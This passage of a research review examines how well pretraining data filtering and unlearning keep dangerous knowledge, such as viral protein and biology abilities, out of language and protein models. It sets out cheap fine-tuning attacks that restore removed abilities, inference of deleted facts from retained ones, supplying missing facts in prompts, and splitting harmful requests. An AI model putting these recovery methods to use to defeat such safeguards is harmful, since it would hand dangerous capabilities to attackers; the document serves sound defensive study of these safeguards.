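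The results also depended heavily on small details of the training. Optimisers track running averages of past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When they shared the averages instead, the model performed far worse on medicine, but a few steps of fine-tuning reversed nearly all of the additional decline. Sharing also badly damaged the model's ability to predict biology text. A developer who checked only how poorly the model performed on medicine at release would therefore have chosen the worse version.

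### Protein models

Protein language models train on amino acid sequences instead of words. They learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect it. These models are small and usually open-weight, and filtering their training data has been the main safeguard.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the sequences. The narrowest removed about 0.1 percent.

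Filtering mainly harmed predictions about viral proteins. The models were scored by the correlation between their predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, which is 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest and the largest model without filtering, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. For other proteins, the rise was practically the same with and without the filter.

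The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that had been left out, checking periodically whether they had caught up with unfiltered models, and in every case they did. Catching up was most expensive for the largest model on the task of filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, where it took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs. (An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations.) At $4 an hour for an H100, a standard AI chip, this costs $47 to $79. The fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at other proteins.

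Fine-tuning on permitted data also recovered part of the ability. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

The cost estimates leave out the work of finding suitable data, but this matters little here because most relevant protein sequences are public. The team could train only one model for each combination of model size and filter, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance.

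### Recovery cost as a share of training

Dollar figures are hard to compare across models of different sizes. It is more useful to ask what fraction of the original training an attacker has to repeat. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

The largest protein model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 315 billion tokens, which works out to about 5,700 exaFLOPs of training compute. Recovery took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or roughly 0.25 to 0.4 percent of that.

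For the other models, token counts are enough for the comparison, since fine-tuning and the original training involve the same number of parameters. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 20.6 billion tokens for their 1.03-billion-parameter model. Undoing both filtering and suppression took 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of that total, while undoing filtering alone took 0.10 million, or 0.0005 percent.

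| Model and protection | Fine-tuning | Original training | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, 1.03 billion parameters, document filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 0.10 million tokens | 20.6 billion tokens | 0.0005 |
| The same model with suppression added | 2.09 million tokens | 20.6 billion tokens | 0.01 |
| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters, document filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | 305 million tokens | 550 billion tokens | 0.06 |
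| Protein model, 3 billion parameters, broadest filter (Maiwald and colleagues) | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 5,700 exaFLOPs | 0.25–0.4 |

The figure for *Deep Ignorance* is the length of the longest attack. Maiwald and colleagues treat that length as the amount needed for recovery, and estimate that an attack that long costs about $50.

All these costs are small. At the chip price and efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assume, the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo suppression would take about 40 seconds on one chip and cost about four cents. An attacker would also have to spend time finding good settings, which Glarou and Jaggi did before counting the tokens.

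The shares give a rough idea of what recovery might cost for a much larger model. If the original training cost $100 million, 0.0005 percent would be $500, 0.01 percent would be $10,000, and 0.4 percent would be $400,000. Almost anyone could afford the first sum, and a well-funded organisation could afford the last. But nobody has published such a test at that scale, and it is unclear whether the shares stay the same as models grow.

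### Why the estimates differ so much

The highest share in the table is several hundred times the lowest. Much of the gap probably comes from how each team defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict PubMed articles as well as the unfiltered model, which had trained on general educational web pages. A model can hardly learn much medicine from 100,000 tokens, so it probably learned the vocabulary and format of journal articles, which the unfiltered model had no special training in either. Rathi and Radford used nearly the same test, which may explain why document filtering did little better than RMU in their study.

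*Deep Ignorance* instead tested whether the model could answer questions. Learning the style of scientific papers helps much less with answering questions than with prediction. The protein study also measured prediction, but its fine-tuning data were the same kind of sequences the unfiltered model had learned from, so a change of style could not explain much of the result.

The filters also differed in how much they let through. A document filter leaves medical sentences in documents about other subjects, and the gap between 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns suggests that a model learns a lot from these fragments. Protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so a filter can remove a whole category almost completely. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist was in between, missing few target documents because the team accepted many false alarms.

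A broader filter helps, but with diminishing returns. In the 650-million-parameter protein model, removing 42 times as many sequences did only 1.6 times as much damage to predictions about viral proteins. The narrow filters harmed predictions about the viral families they removed but had little effect on those about other viruses.

The subject being filtered matters for the same reason. A protein model apparently learns little about one viral family from related ones, whereas ordinary text about health, biology and daily life overlaps with medicine. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering and less well for niche topics. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate abilities as closely connected as attacking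 and defending computer systems.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduces larger models' performance on the unwanted subject more than smaller models', as did Maiwald and colleagues. Filtered models still improve at the subject with size, but much more slowly than unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover the subject, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

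Most of the disagreement may come from how each team set the amount of original training. Rathi and Radford followed the usual practice of training larger models on more data, as did Glarou and Jaggi. Between Glarou and Jaggi's smallest and largest models, the original training grew ninefold, while the fine-tuning needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens. As a share of the original training, it fell from about 0.006 to 0.0005 percent. The fine-tuning needed to undo suppression grew fivefold, so its share fell less, from 0.017 to 0.01 percent. Suppression's advantage over filtering therefore grew with model size partly because filtering did not become harder to undo.

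Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so any increase in fine-tuning raised the share. The share was about 0.1 percent for the 150-million-parameter model and about a third of a percent for the 650-million-parameter model. For the largest model, it was between 0.25 and 0.4 percent, a range too wide to show whether the share rose any further.

If the protein team had increased the training data in proportion to model size, the share might well have fallen for them too, because the largest model had 20 times as many parameters as the 150-million-parameter one but needed only about two to five times as many tokens to recover. However, the damage from filtering was still growing when training stopped, so more training data would probably also have increased the number of tokens needed to recover.

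The total computing an attacker needs rises with size in both kinds of model, because each token takes more computing in a larger model. The share of training compute matters when an attacker is choosing between modifying somebody else's model and training one. On all the current evidence, modifying an existing model saves more than 99 percent of the computing.

### Filtering in released models

*Deep Ignorance* cites public statements by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic that they filter harmful material out of their training data. It found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was, or how they judged whether it worked. Casper and colleagues also report that the documents published with new models often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much computing it took.

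Without these details, outsiders cannot tell why filtering succeeds in one model and fails in another. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues that found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language model. Casper's group suspects the result depends on how a developer filters the data, but says the missing information makes precise comparisons difficult.

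Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they left out. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and its developers reported that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Another team later fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded genomes and improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit. But nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

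Rathi and Radford suggest another use for filtering, in models that companies keep on their own servers. A company could offer the filtered model to the public and a fully capable version to users it trusts. It could make the capable version by training the filtered model further on the missing material, instead of training a second model from scratch. They expect this to be fairly cheap for the company but still expensive for an attacker. That difference would be hard to maintain for an open-weight model, since an attacker with the weights and suitable data could do the same training.

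Keeping the removed documents private makes sense because they would make a convenient training set for an attacker, but that does not explain why companies withhold the rest. The *Deep Ignorance* team kept its removed documents private but published its methods, the percentage of documents it removed, the cost of filtering, and the models, including an unfiltered one.

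## Inferring a missing fact or being given it

The attacks on filtered models discussed so far all retrain the model, but an attacker may not need to. The model might infer a missing fact from documents that the filter let through, or a user might put the fact in the prompt. Even a filter that caught every statement of the fact would not prevent either.

### A city known only by its distances

A model does out-of-context reasoning when it draws a conclusion from evidence scattered through its training data, with none of that evidence in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by replacing Paris's name with the label "City 50337" and fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances between City 50337 and known cities, such as 16,900 km to Sydney.

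That distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second known city gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually identifies the right one. So no single training example contains the answer. The team used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, because a very short distance would have made the task trivial. They also added random errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

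The team trained ten models, each on 25,225 examples covering five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), or 5,045 per city. The training questions covered compass directions as well as distances. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When they had to pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57 percent. The team didn't test how few examples were needed, which matters for filtering because a good filter leaves few clues.

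Finding the city was one of five tasks.

| Task | Training examples | What the model has to infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | Distances to known cities | Which city it is |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a labelled function | The function's formula |
| Mixture of Functions | Inputs and outputs of two unlabelled functions | Which two functions produced them |
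| Parity Learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden digit |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models were often wrong about the exact bias, but the team could use the probabilities they gave to identify which of the two coins they had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

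GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where both were tested (fine-tuning GPT-4 on the Functions task would have cost too much). On Locations, GPT-4 was also better at the training exercise, predicting distances with an average error of about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks it was no better at the training exercise, so its advantage came from drawing better conclusions from the same data. This suggests that more capable models are better at this kind of inference, though OpenAI may also have built or fine-tuned the two models differently.

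Performance was much worse on complex structures. GPT-3.5 could usually state a formula such as x + 14, and even x + 883, but struggled when a formula combined multiplication and addition. With two unlabelled functions, it did better than chance but was usually wrong. The team thought 2024 models were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because real cases would require much more complex reasoning.

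### Combining two facts

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that models failed at a problem that seems easier, combining two facts they had learned in training. The researchers invented people with names such as ReverentDawn, gave each a birth year between 1991 and 2010, and fine-tuned models until the models could recall more than 90 percent of the training facts. If a model had learned when one person was born and that a second person was born in the same year, for example, they asked it for the second person's birth year.

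The main model, with 13 billion parameters, answered 5.0 percent of these questions correctly, the same as guessing among twenty years. When asked whether two people whose birth years it had learned in training were born in the same year, it was right 50.8 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. With the same facts in the prompt, it answered both kinds of question correctly every time. Neither putting the two facts next to each other in the training text nor training on solved examples helped much.

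Hu and colleagues attribute the model's errors more to recall than to reasoning. When they trained the model to write down both birth years before comparing them, its accuracy improved. But its accuracy stayed at chance on questions where it first had to recall which people shared a birth year.

GPT-3.5 could find Paris, but these models could not combine two birth years. GPT-3.5 was probably a stronger model, but the training also rewarded different things. Once a model has worked out where City 50337 is, it can predict every further distance better, so training pushes it towards the answer thousands of times. Working out an invented person's birth year from someone else's does not help a model predict its training sentences. If this explanation is right, a model is most likely to infer a missing fact when the fact would help it predict a lot of the remaining text.

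Later experiments fit this picture fairly well. *Behemoth* (2026) trained models on invented facts such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". A model that inferred the third kind of fact from the first two would need very little extra capacity to store it. But adding the third kind reduced the number of people a model could learn accurately by about a third, to around 80,000. The models seem to have memorised many of the implied facts separately.

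Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" without writing out the steps. The models learned to do this only when trained on many solved questions. In the larger of two datasets, 20,000 questions were enough for chains of two facts. Chains of three took about 200,000 questions, and chains of four about two million. Longer chains needed more questions mainly because they allow more combinations of relations. With 20 kinds of relation, there are 400 ways to chain two of them and 160,000 ways to chain four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two places of a four-fact chain, 20,000 questions were again enough.

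Results with a larger model were mixed. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots: Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put sample answers in the prompt, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked the model its name. German answers made it more likely to call itself Pangolin, so it had connected the examples with a description from its training. But it struggled to identify the other two, and answers in Axolotl's style made it less likely to call itself Axolotl.

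Most of these experiments tested silent reasoning, but current models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Writing out the reasoning should help a model combine facts whenever it can recall each one separately. A user can also ask for the facts one at a time and combine them.

### Deducing a deleted fact

Unlearning a single fact is therefore not enough if the model still knows other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented family. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, anyone can deduce the deleted fact. (The rules in this example ignore stepchildren and half-siblings.)

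Blocking the deduction takes more deletions than it may seem. Add a sister, Ada, and suppose the model knows six more facts:

- Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Wyatt's sister is Ada.
- Ada's mother is Camila.
- Ada's father is Xavier.

The developer must delete the statement about Wyatt's mother, since it restates the target fact. Suppose the developer also deletes the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's sister is Ada, which blocks both obvious two-step deductions. Wyatt and Ada still have the same father, so they must be siblings, and Ada's mother is Camila, so Camila must be Wyatt's mother too.

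One way to hide the target fact is to delete it along with everything that links Wyatt to the family, namely his mother, his father and his sister. That takes four deletions to hide one fact, and the model can no longer identify Wyatt's father. Deleting everything that links Camila to the family instead would work equally well and also take four deletions.

Wu and colleagues built a larger version with 100 invented people, 400 family facts and 48 rules of deduction. Blocking the deduction of a single fact could require deleting more than ten others. They fine-tuned four models on the data and tried four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time. They measured recall, the share of the necessary deletions a method had made, and accuracy, the share of all other facts the model still knew. No method averaged 80 percent or more on both. The best, applied to a 7-billion-parameter model,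 kept only 77 percent of the other facts when its recall was at least 80 percent.

Even a recall of 0.8 is a failure, because any recall below 1 means by definition that at least one deduction still works. One unbroken chain of relatives is enough to identify Wyatt's mother. Larger models did somewhat better, possibly because related facts are more closely connected in them and tend to disappear together.

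Newer research has found more efficient sets of deletions. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested facts about Harry Potter characters on two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. After the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings is removed from a model, it may still be possible to infer it from the fact that they have the same parents. For each of 100 target facts, the team searched the model for chains of facts that implied the target. They gave each fact a weight, which was lower if the model had less confidence in it. They then calculated a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that includes at least one link from every chain they had found.

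The table gives the results for one unlearning method, a version of NPO that also trains on facts the model should keep. The chain score is 0 if the model's confidence in the supporting facts is unchanged and 1 if every chain has lost a link.

| Model | Facts to unlearn | Chain score | Nearby facts with unchanged answers (%) | Reasoning test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, targets only | 100 | 0.56 | 95 | 88.0 |
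| Qwen, minimum cut | 236 | 0.88 | 89 | 88.6 |
| Qwen, all supporting facts | 616 | 0.95 | 61 | 88.2 |
| Gemma, targets only | 100 | 0.39 | 93 | 77.8 |
| Gemma, minimum cut | 232 | 0.58 | 84 | 74.4 |
| Gemma, all supporting facts | 639 | 1.00 | 20 | 66.2 |

The minimum cut needed about 1.3 extra deletions per target, far fewer than the ten or more that Wu and colleagues sometimes needed. One likely reason is that many targets depend on the same supporting facts, so one deletion can protect several targets. The search also missed some chains and found none for 4 to 7 percent of the targets. But Wang and colleagues chose the targets with the most supporting chains, so a typical fact might need fewer deletions.

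Deleting every supporting fact did much more damage, changing Gemma's answers to four fifths of the questions about nearby facts. With two other unlearning methods, it reduced Gemma's score on the reasoning test to zero. Even the minimum cut became less effective as the number of targets grew. Averaged over five methods on Qwen, the chain score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Dangerous biology involves far more than 200 facts, and nobody has fully mapped how they imply one another.

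Neither study retrained its models after unlearning to check whether the deleted facts would come back. The facts might well have, because both studies used methods such as NPO, and training on ten unrelated examples was enough to undo most of NPO's effect on biology questions.

Family trees are also unusually tidy. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) covers six kinds of inference. One is substitution, which means that if two names refer to the same thing, whatever is true under one name is true under the other. For instance, a developer who deletes a fact about a chemical under its common name might leave it in place under its systematic name.

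### Supplying the fact in the prompt

In their tiger example, Shumailov and colleagues described a user who restores a deleted concept by defining it in the prompt. They call this "ununlearning" and express it roughly as

M(x) ≈ M′(prompt + x)

With the right text in the prompt, a model that has undergone unlearning answers questions about the removed subject much as the original model would. For example, a developer might remove every mention of the word "bomb" from the training data. A user could then describe a substance with the relevant properties under an invented name, and the model could reason about it using the chemistry it still knows.

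Their paper has no experiments, but *Deep Ignorance* includes a direct test. The team had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the unwanted part of biology. They put each question to the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when they had the abstract.

This evidence is limited because a model only had to find the answer in a short passage. The team had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand. The test did not cover the harder task of using a page of laboratory instructions to solve a practical problem.

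Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented them from using the abstracts. The two safeguards complement each other, because circuit breaking interferes with text on the subject wherever it comes from. But when the team fine-tuned the models on the unwanted papers and also supplied the abstracts, no combination of defences worked.

A model with a search tool can find the missing text without the user's help. *Deep Ignorance* points out that the model may then add little, because the user could have run the same search. This is a fair point when the answer is a single sentence on a public page, but a weaker one when someone has to find, understand and combine many technical documents, which is much of what people now use these models for.

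A model's existing knowledge still seems to matter when it can search. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) found that web pages led two Qwen models to give more harmful answers on subjects the models knew more about. This suggests filtering could make search less useful to an attacker, although neither model was filtered.

Models are also clearly better at using a plain statement of a missing fact than raw evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the hidden cities when it was given up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them. It had to answer without written reasoning, which made the task harder. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models that could reason at length, including GPT-5 and Gemini models. They had to work out the layout of an unfamiliar space from a random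 walk through it, then use that layout in a new task. Most did better than open-weight models, but none solved the task completely. Stronger models may have improved on this since.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They concede that filters have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. If a model refuses to discuss one chemical recipe but not another, the refusal can also give the user a clue about which one works.

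A company that keeps its model on its own servers can make use of the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance* suggests offering everyone a filtered model and letting it consult a database of the sensitive material only for trusted users. This would be simpler than retraining the model for those users, and the company could withdraw access at any time.

### What a model can infer and what someone must supply

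A model can infer a missing fact only if what it still knows rules out the alternatives. Distances from known cities leave one possible position for City 50337, and a few facts about Wyatt's relatives leave one possible mother. Similarly, enough examples of a simple formula's inputs and outputs leave one possible formula.

Names, dates and the results of particular experiments are different, because often nothing else implies them. If a model has no other information about an invented person born between 1991 and 2010, it has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing the birth year, however well it reasons. GPT-3.5 could name City 50337 only because its earlier training data mentioned Paris. A model whose training data had never mentioned Paris could still use the distances to estimate the city's latitude and longitude, but it could not work out the city's name from them.

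Technical subjects contain some facts that a learner can infer and others that the learner must be given. General chemistry may explain why a reaction should work, while the temperature that gives the best yield may be known only from a laboratory's records. Filtering should therefore protect measurements and other specific details better than the principles behind them. But the principles can narrow the range of values worth trying, so an attacker with a laboratory may need fewer experiments to find the missing values.

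## Language models trained only on old texts

Hidden cities and invented families test whether a model can work out one missing fact. Vintage language models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, allow a much larger test of re-derivation because they lack everything people discovered afterwards. If the training text stops in 1900, it contains nothing about relativity or quantum theory. Researchers can then give the model the evidence physicists had at the time and see whether it reaches the same conclusions.

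Asking a modern model to behave as if its knowledge stopped earlier is no substitute for training one only on old texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions do not reliably remove what the model learned later. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead gave modern models known discoveries rewritten as puzzles without the usual technical terms. But a model that solves such a puzzle may have recognised the discovery, which a model trained only on earlier texts could not do.

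### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described a test of this kind for general-purpose AI. Developers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

In a stricter design, a committee of experts would assemble the training text and choose the discovery, without telling the developers which one it had chosen. The team running the test would describe the problems scientists of the period faced without pointing to the clues that turned out to matter. The model could also request the result of any experiment possible at the time.

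No vintage model has come close to passing. In the best-known attempt, independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article that draws on reporting in *Nature*, writes that Hla told the model about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it the thought experiment of a person in a closed lift who cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

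In one answer about the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy. But the model did not develop the idea, and most of its other answers failed. According to Zhang, it could produce plausible physics language but was mostly imitating phrases from old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

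Even the near miss is weaker evidence than it looks. The lift was Einstein's own thought experiment from 1907, so Hla gave the model part of the discovery along with the evidence. Someone who already knows the right answer can also pick one promising sentence out of many bad ones, which a physicist in 1900 could not have done.

The model may also have been influenced by modern text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested Hla's GPT-1900, which appears to be the same model or a closely related one. They report that it was trained for conversation on answers written freely by modern language models. Such answers can carry modern ideas even if they never mention a modern fact.

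### talkie and its modern twin

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest vintage model with a detailed public description (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because American works from before 1931 are out of copyright.

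They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. Comparing the two models separates the effect of the old text from that of model size. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut its lead in general knowledge by about half. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

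On questions about its own period, talkie does better than the web-trained version. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on material from English texts of 1831–1930. The base version of talkie chose the right words to fill gaps in a passage 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the web-trained version. On questions of knowledge and inference, the scores were 44.0 and 34.1 percent. So talkie learned a good deal from its old books, and its weak results on modern tests are partly due to the questions in those tests.

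Computer programming is a good test of what a vintage model can do beyond the old books it was trained on, because nobody had built a digital computer by 1930. Levine and colleagues gave a series of vintage models and their modern twins short Python programming problems. Each prompt included a few working programs as examples, and each model had 100 tries at each problem.

The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the program that decodes it. It copied the encoding program and changed one plus sign to a minus sign.

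Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions, which is plausible, but one changed character is weak evidence. The model also needed the examples, because Python's symbols and commands are conventions that it could not have deduced from books of 1930. The test measures how well a model can reason with a few pages of new material, which is only part of what re-derivation requires.

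### How later knowledge gets in

A vintage model is a fair test only if its training text stops at the chosen date. Levine and colleagues' report shows that talkie was contaminated with later text, although they call such models "contamination-free by construction". They used a program to discard documents with words or phrases too modern for 1930, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters had still clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

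In one published answer, talkie correctly named Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed three of his laws, but it gave 1935 as the date of two laws passed in 1933. These mistakes suggest it had picked up fragments rather than a full account.

Filtering documents by date can let in later text, even though most documents have a date. Library records can be wrong, and a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old book. Luo and colleagues found another cause when they built TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1913. The model could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both answers to volumes of long-running series, which the library had dated by the year the series began. A 1960s volume of a journal founded in 1890 could therefore pass the filter.

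To measure such leaks, they asked several vintage models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. In the table, an event counts as recalled if the answer added correct information to what the question had mentioned. The table also gives scores on difficult school science questions, where guessing gets about 25 percent. Where a model has two versions, the recall figures are for the conversational version and the science scores are for the base version.

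| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (billions) | Events before cutoff recalled (%) | Events after cutoff recalled (%) | School science (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 53.3 | 0.9 | 35.6 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 20.3 | 0.6 | 27.9 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 13.5 | 0.2 | 23.9 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 22.9 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 |

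For talkie, 0.9 percent is about nine events out of 1,025. When the answer also had to give the right year, talkie recalled none and TypewriterLM recalled one.

These rates depend partly on how well the models recall what they were trained on. TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of the earlier events, so it presumably also failed to recall some later events that were in its training text. If it recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 3 percent of the later events leaked into its training text. The same calculation for talkie gives about 2 percent. The true figures could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and so is harder to recall. They could also be lower, because a model can sometimes guess a correct detail from the question.

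Another common check measures how much an event surprises the model. The measure is

surprise = −log₂(p) / n

where p is the probability the model gives to a description of the event and n is the description's length in bytes (roughly, characters). A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, for example, scores 1.2 bits per byte. With nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*, talkie's surprise rose after 1930, most of all for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for their own model, but not for a modern one.

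*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840 and a test based on histories that scholars compiled later. The model's prediction error, relative to that of modern models, rose for events after 1840. The error also rose for other models trained on older text, including one whose training data contained the test text. This makes the rise weaker evidence of a clean cutoff, because it can reflect how a model's training text is spread over time, even if that text doesn't stop at the cutoff.

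Leaks of later text into the training data make a vintage model's successes harder to trust, because the model may be recalling a correct answer rather than working it out. A failure by talkie is still informative, because any leaked text about the answer would have made the task easier.

### Why the failures set no upper limit

These failures don't show that a model cannot re-derive a major discovery, because the models are very weak. A school science score of 27.9 percent is barely above guessing, and GPT-1900 scored slightly below it. A model that cannot answer such questions is unlikely to discover general relativity. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of talkie's parameters, scored 51.6 percent on the same questions.

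These models also used little computing power in training. By the usual rule of thumb, training talkie took about 20,000 exaFLOPs, roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

Poor text also handicaps these models, because the software that turns scanned pages into text often garbles them. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on the output of ordinary scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on the same texts copied out by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 percent. Newer scanning software, built on AI models, makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts that the models being trained are not supposed to see.

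More computing alone will not solve this, because the amount of text written before 1931 is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. They hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, but no vintage model larger than talkie seems to be public yet. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie as one of the largest.

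### Proofs that nobody had written down

Much stronger models have derived results that no one knew. For example, Zhang reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

Testing an AI on an open problem rules out leaks of the answer into its training text. The AI could not have remembered the disproof, because nobody had written one.

There is some dispute about what kind of reasoning such results involve. Zahavy argued in *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026) that a language model could plausibly prove theorems from given premises but was "structurally incapable" of proposing new premises. In Zahavy's account, Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising from observations and could not deduce its starting assumptions from anything more basic, so he had to make a leap.

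Settling a conjecture fits the first half of that argument, because the question and the rules already exist. The second half is harder to assess, because vintage models are too weak to show that larger ones could never make such a leap, and the Erdős result already suggests some originality. According to Zhang, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers that result a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced small new abstractions and did not just search by brute force. But Mullainathan adds that the AI, unlike Einstein, was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

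That distinction is not very reassuring for developers, because most of what they would want to keep from a model is much less original than general relativity, and the model might reach it by combining published ideas.

A more important limitation is that the AI that disproved the conjecture had modern mathematics to draw on, whereas a developer who filters out a subject removes the neighbouring results and methods as well as the dangerous conclusion. Vintage models do have a great deal withheld from them, but they are weak, so neither case shows how a strong model would do with one subject missing. A better test would be to remove a branch of mathematics from modern training text, train a capable model on the rest, and ask it for the missing theorems.

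### Knowledge that needs an experiment

In mathematics, a model can also check its work entirely on a computer, which it can't do in most dangerous subjects. It can try thousands of approaches, and a proof-checking program such as Lean will reject the invalid ones.

A theory can be free of contradictions and still be wrong. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a rival to general relativity shortly before Einstein finished it. Nordström's theory was consistent, but it implied that the sun would not bend starlight, and astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919. A model with a cutoff of 1911 might have derived both theories, but it would have needed other evidence to choose between them. The stricter Einstein test allows for this by providing experimental results on request.

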